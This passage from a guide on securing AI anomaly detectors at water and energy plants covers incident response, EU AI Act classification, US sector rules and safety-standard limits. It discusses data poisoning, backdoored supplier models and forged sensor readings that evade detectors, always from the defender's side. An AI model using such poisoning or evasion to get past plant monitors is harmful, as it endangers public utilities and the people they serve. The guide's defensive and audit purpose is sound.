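4. **Preserve the evidence.** GCSB warns that switching a machine off can destroy information that investigators need. The utility should leave the detector's server running but disconnected, if that is safe, until a specialist has copied its memory. It should also copy and hash the model, its threshold, the logs, the training data, the PLC's program and the sensor's settings. Someone should photograph the sensor and its seals before anyone touches them. The October practices list evidence collection before shutdown, but where the process is in danger, an operator should act first and write down what changed.

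5. **Check the physical readings.** The engineer follows the level reading along its path. The sensor, PLC and SCADA all show 2.40 metres, while the gauge and the pressure both indicate 2.50, so the error starts at the sensor. To check the outflow meter, the operator shuts the inlet for ten minutes and watches the gauge. A fall of 15 centimetres over 300 square metres is 45 cubic metres, or 4.5 a minute, which matches the meter. After 6 a.m., the level sensor reads correctly again. A worn sensor rarely keeps such regular hours, although one affected by the cold at night might.

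6. **Find the last trusted data and model.** A CUSUM chart gives a rough starting date for a shift, which is the day after its sum was last zero. Here that is 12 May. The maintenance log shows that a contractor serviced the sensor on 28 April, so the utility treats everything from that day as suspect. Version 6 learned from records up to the end of June and has to go. Version 5 went into use in June, after the attack began, but because of the 60-day quarantine its training data ended on 31 March. The utility should therefore choose a version by the date of its last training record, and check the stored copy against its signature before using it.

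7. **Rebuild.** Restoring version 5 on a server that the intruder still controls would achieve little. The utility reinstalls the server from clean media, changes the passwords and keys, replaces the level sensor and compares the PLC's program with its tested copy. If it needs a new version of the detector, it can train one on signed records from before 28 April. That loses this summer's demand, but last summer's records can take its place.

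8. **Test.** The restored or new version goes through the usual retraining gates and the replay test. The utility also adds this attack to its library. The detector should catch the 10-centimetre error. It can't be expected to catch the 5-centimetre one, which is within the 6 centimetres that even the first version tolerated, so the chart has to detect that.

9. **Return to service.** The October practices call for checking and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and the same caution suits a detector. For the first two weeks, it could run while operators continue with extra gauge readings, some of them at night. The utility should switch the chart back on with a head start, meaning that its sums begin above zero. JMP, another maker of statistical software, cites calculations showing that this speeds up the response to an existing fault and has little effect when nothing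 is wrong. If the sums start at 2.5, a remaining error of one standard deviation would typically raise an alarm on the sixth day instead of the eleventh.

10. **Report.** The last three October practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. An opinion piece in CyberScoop recommends the voluntary checklist in CISA's AI playbook, which covers information from first detection to technical analysis. The full report can wait until the tank is safe and the evidence is secure, but a warning to the sensor's supplier and the contractor's other customers should go out on the first day, since they may have the same device. If the utility never establishes whether the sensor was faulty or tampered with, the report should give the evidence for each and leave the cause open.

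## Meeting standards and law

An owner may have to show a regulator, insurer or customer that a plant's AI is protected. Independent assessors can certify equipment against standards such as IEC 62443, but owners have to follow those standards only if a law or contract requires it. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is unusual among binding rules that apply to plants because it names poisoning and evasion attacks.

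### When plant AI is high-risk in the European Union

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger either. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation or convenience, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

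If the fictional water utility were in the EU, its proposed inlet model might count as a safety component, even though its purpose is to optimise costs by filling the tank when electricity is cheap. A misled model could empty the tank, and the resulting loss of pressure could contaminate the water. The independent high-level switch makes overflow a weaker reason to classify the model this way, but it doesn't protect against an empty tank.

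The Act's introduction describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, they directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can function without them. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that draft European Commission guidelines add the condition that the organisation using the AI must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at a large city's water supplier but not at a small utility.

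The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking water distribution | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Anomaly detection in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Energy demand forecasting, with safety functions handled separately | No |
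| Forecasting of grid imbalances | No |
| Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines, with independent safety systems | No |
| Monitoring of grid networks solely for cybersecurity | No |

The two grid anomaly detectors could be the same software with different stated purposes. An auditor should therefore compare the provider's description with how operators use the software. If the utility uses its tank detector only to find intruders, the detector probably falls outside the high-risk category. If operators rely on it to keep the tank from running dry, the case for including it is stronger.

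The imbalance example is hard to reconcile with the new definition. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. It published the examples before the July amendments, so it may revise them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the software company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

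AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. The July amendments moved machinery to a separate regime. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What Article 15 requires

The Act's main provision on attacks, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion) and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training.

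Systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A detector that retrains only on records it accepted arguably creates this risk, because its own outputs determine its training data. A utility that trains its own detector and puts it into service would probably count as the provider.

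Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold. It uses terms such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", and only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare accuracy under attack. A supplier could therefore declare 99.7% accuracy for the convolutional detector that failed on every record after a 1% shift. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the legal difficulties in these provisions.

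A provider can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The recitals to the July amendments limit this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers. An auditor should check whether the declaration, and the tests behind it, address poisoning and evasion.

The Act requires providers to monitor a system's performance after sale. Organisations that use high-risk AI must also monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for investigating poisoning that takes years.

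The amendments left Article 15 unchanged but delayed its application. It applies to high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change, so the utility should record why it thinks each new version does or doesn't count as one.

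Other EU law may apply in the meantime. The NIS2 Directive requires many water and energy suppliers to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents, whether or not AI is involved.

### Binding rules in the United States

US sector rules protect computers and networks in general. They can cover an AI system as software or equipment, but they don't set tests for poisoning or evasion.

| Sector | Binding rule | How it can reach AI |
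|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Critical Infrastructure Protection standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Access control, change control, supplier risk and monitoring for covered systems on the high-voltage grid |
| Pipelines | Security directives from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Network separation, access control and continuous monitoring at designated pipelines |
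| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule 10 CFR 73.54 | Protection of digital systems that support safety, security and emergency functions |
| Water | America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | Risk assessments and emergency plans that cover computer systems, for utilities serving more than 3,300 people |

Under NERC's definitions, AI can fall outside such rules. An electronic device is a covered grid asset if its loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that adjusts voltage in real time could meet that test, but a server that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably wouldn't, even though a falsified forecast could leave the grid short of power the next day.

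In 2025, federal regulators approved a NERC standard for monitoring traffic inside control networks, and compliance phases in over several years. The monitoring could reveal an intruder who forges readings, but it won't measure how many forged readings a detector misses. TSA's directives expire unless the agency renews them, and it proposed permanent rules in 2024. Owners should confirm the current text and compliance dates with their regulator.

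NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI, using AI for defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks. It has also been developing security controls for several kinds of AI, including predictive models, and a profile for AI in critical infrastructure. The critical infrastructure profile was at the concept stage in spring 2026. An owner should check whether NIST has since finalised these documents before citing them in a contract.

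### Why AI standards fit plants poorly

In December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that international AI standards were broadly aimed at office IT. They recommended three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), including TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. They require developers and operators to consider poisoning in their threat models, test security before release, and monitor logs for signs of drift or poisoning.

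ETSI followed this with a European Standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. It has a more formal status but is still a baseline for AI in every industry. An assessor can use it to check whether the utility tested its detector, but the utility still has to set the 20- and 100-minute limits itself. Meeting the standard also doesn't automatically demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. For that, the EU must list a standard in its Official Journal. Delays in preparing such standards were one reason for the Act's new dates.

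Other guidance published since December 2025 has filled only part of the gap. CISA's zero-trust guide for plants does not cover AI, and the Australian-led guidance on agents is mainly for office IT.

The IEC 62443 series includes security requirements for owners, integrators and equipment makers of industrial control systems. Several organisations certify products against it. Its four security levels correspond to increasingly serious threats, from accidental misuse at level 1 to well-resourced specialists at level 4. The utility's assumed attacker, who knows the control logic, is closest to level 3.

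IEC 62443 helps protect against poisoning by controlling who can change the historian or the training server. It also requires monitoring and input checks, which would reject an impossible reading but accept a plausible forged one. A certificate for the detector's server is therefore good evidence that logins and software updates are secure, but very little evidence that the detector can withstand evasion.

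### Why a learned model is hard to fit to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, meaning the reliable operation of equipment that keeps a process safe. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Average chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
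| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

With yearly tests, the float switch's 1% chance of failure is at the edge of SIL 1. Monthly tests would lower it to the SIL 3 range. But a SIL 3 claim has to cover the valve and wiring too, and the standard has requirements for fault tolerance and development.

This arithmetic works because hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can estimate. Software faults are different because the same conditions produce the same error every time. IEC 61508 deals with them mainly through careful specification, design and testing. A learned model is difficult to assess by these methods because no engineer has specified every combination of readings it should accept, and engineers can't read its rules from its parameters. Part 3 of the standard (2010) advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

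An attacker makes a failure rate even less meaningful. Let *m(x)* be 1 if a detector misses a forged set of readings *x*, and 0 if it catches it. If forgeries occurred at random with probabilities *p(x)*, the chance of a miss would be:

Σ *p(x)* × *m(x)*

An attacker who knows the detector's weaknesses instead gets the worst case:

max *m(x)*, over every *x* that the attacker can produce

Suppose there are 200 equally likely forgeries and the detector misses one. The random failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the SIL 2 range. An attacker who finds the missed forgery can use it every time, raising the failure rate to 100%.

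More random testing won't establish how often a detector misses an attacker's forgeries. If a detector catches 299 independent forgeries in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of forgeries chosen in the same way, but an attacker will choose them differently. Redundancy also helps less against attacks than against random faults. Two independent switches that each fail 1% of the time fail together only 0.01% of the time, but one set of forged readings may fool two detectors at once.

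IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats when a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable, but engineers still can't treat an attack as a random failure. *Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, discusses ways to combine AI with conventional safeguards. The simplest approach for the utility is to base any SIL claim on the switch and its valve, without counting the detector.

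### Evidence an auditor should accept

Certificates and policies can show that an owner followed a process, but an auditor also needs test records from the system in use, including records of failed tests. The auditor should choose a few records at random and trace each back to the original readings.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that looks sufficient but isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Training data is protected | Daily signed exports, hashes stored away from the historian, and comparisons with gauge readings and shift logs | An encrypted database or valid signature, since the readings may have been false before anyone signed them |
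| Retraining hasn't gradually poisoned the model | Every version's results on the same trusted records, including the smallest level error it detects | Proof that each version performs about as well as the previous one |
| The detector withstands forged readings | Missed attacks and false alarms, counted separately, with the altered signals and the attacker's knowledge stated | A high F1 score on SWaT, or a penetration test of the server |
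| The supplier's model has no backdoor | No test can prove this, but training records, a review of the code and comparison with a separately trained model all help | A hash or certificate from the supplier, who may not know about the backdoor |
| Monitoring would reveal a failing model | Regular tests on randomly chosen attacks, with a pass mark set in advance, and timed operator responses | A steady number of alerts on a dashboard |
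| The assistant can't change the plant | A failed attempt to write to a controller using the assistant's own account | An instruction in its prompt not to make changes |
| A person checks every action | Time spent on each request, and the share of planted wrong recommendations that operators rejected | A complete set of approval signatures |
| The process stays safe if the AI is wrong | A full test from the independent sensor to the valve, with wiring diagrams that show no shared parts | A SIL certificate for one component |
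| The plant can run without the AI | Records of an exercise that included a shift change, with staffing and response times | A written fallback plan that nobody has rehearsed |
| The system complies with the AI Act | Written reasons for its classification, a stated purpose that matches its use and, if it is high-risk, tests for poisoning and evasion | A general product-security declaration that doesn't cover those attacks |
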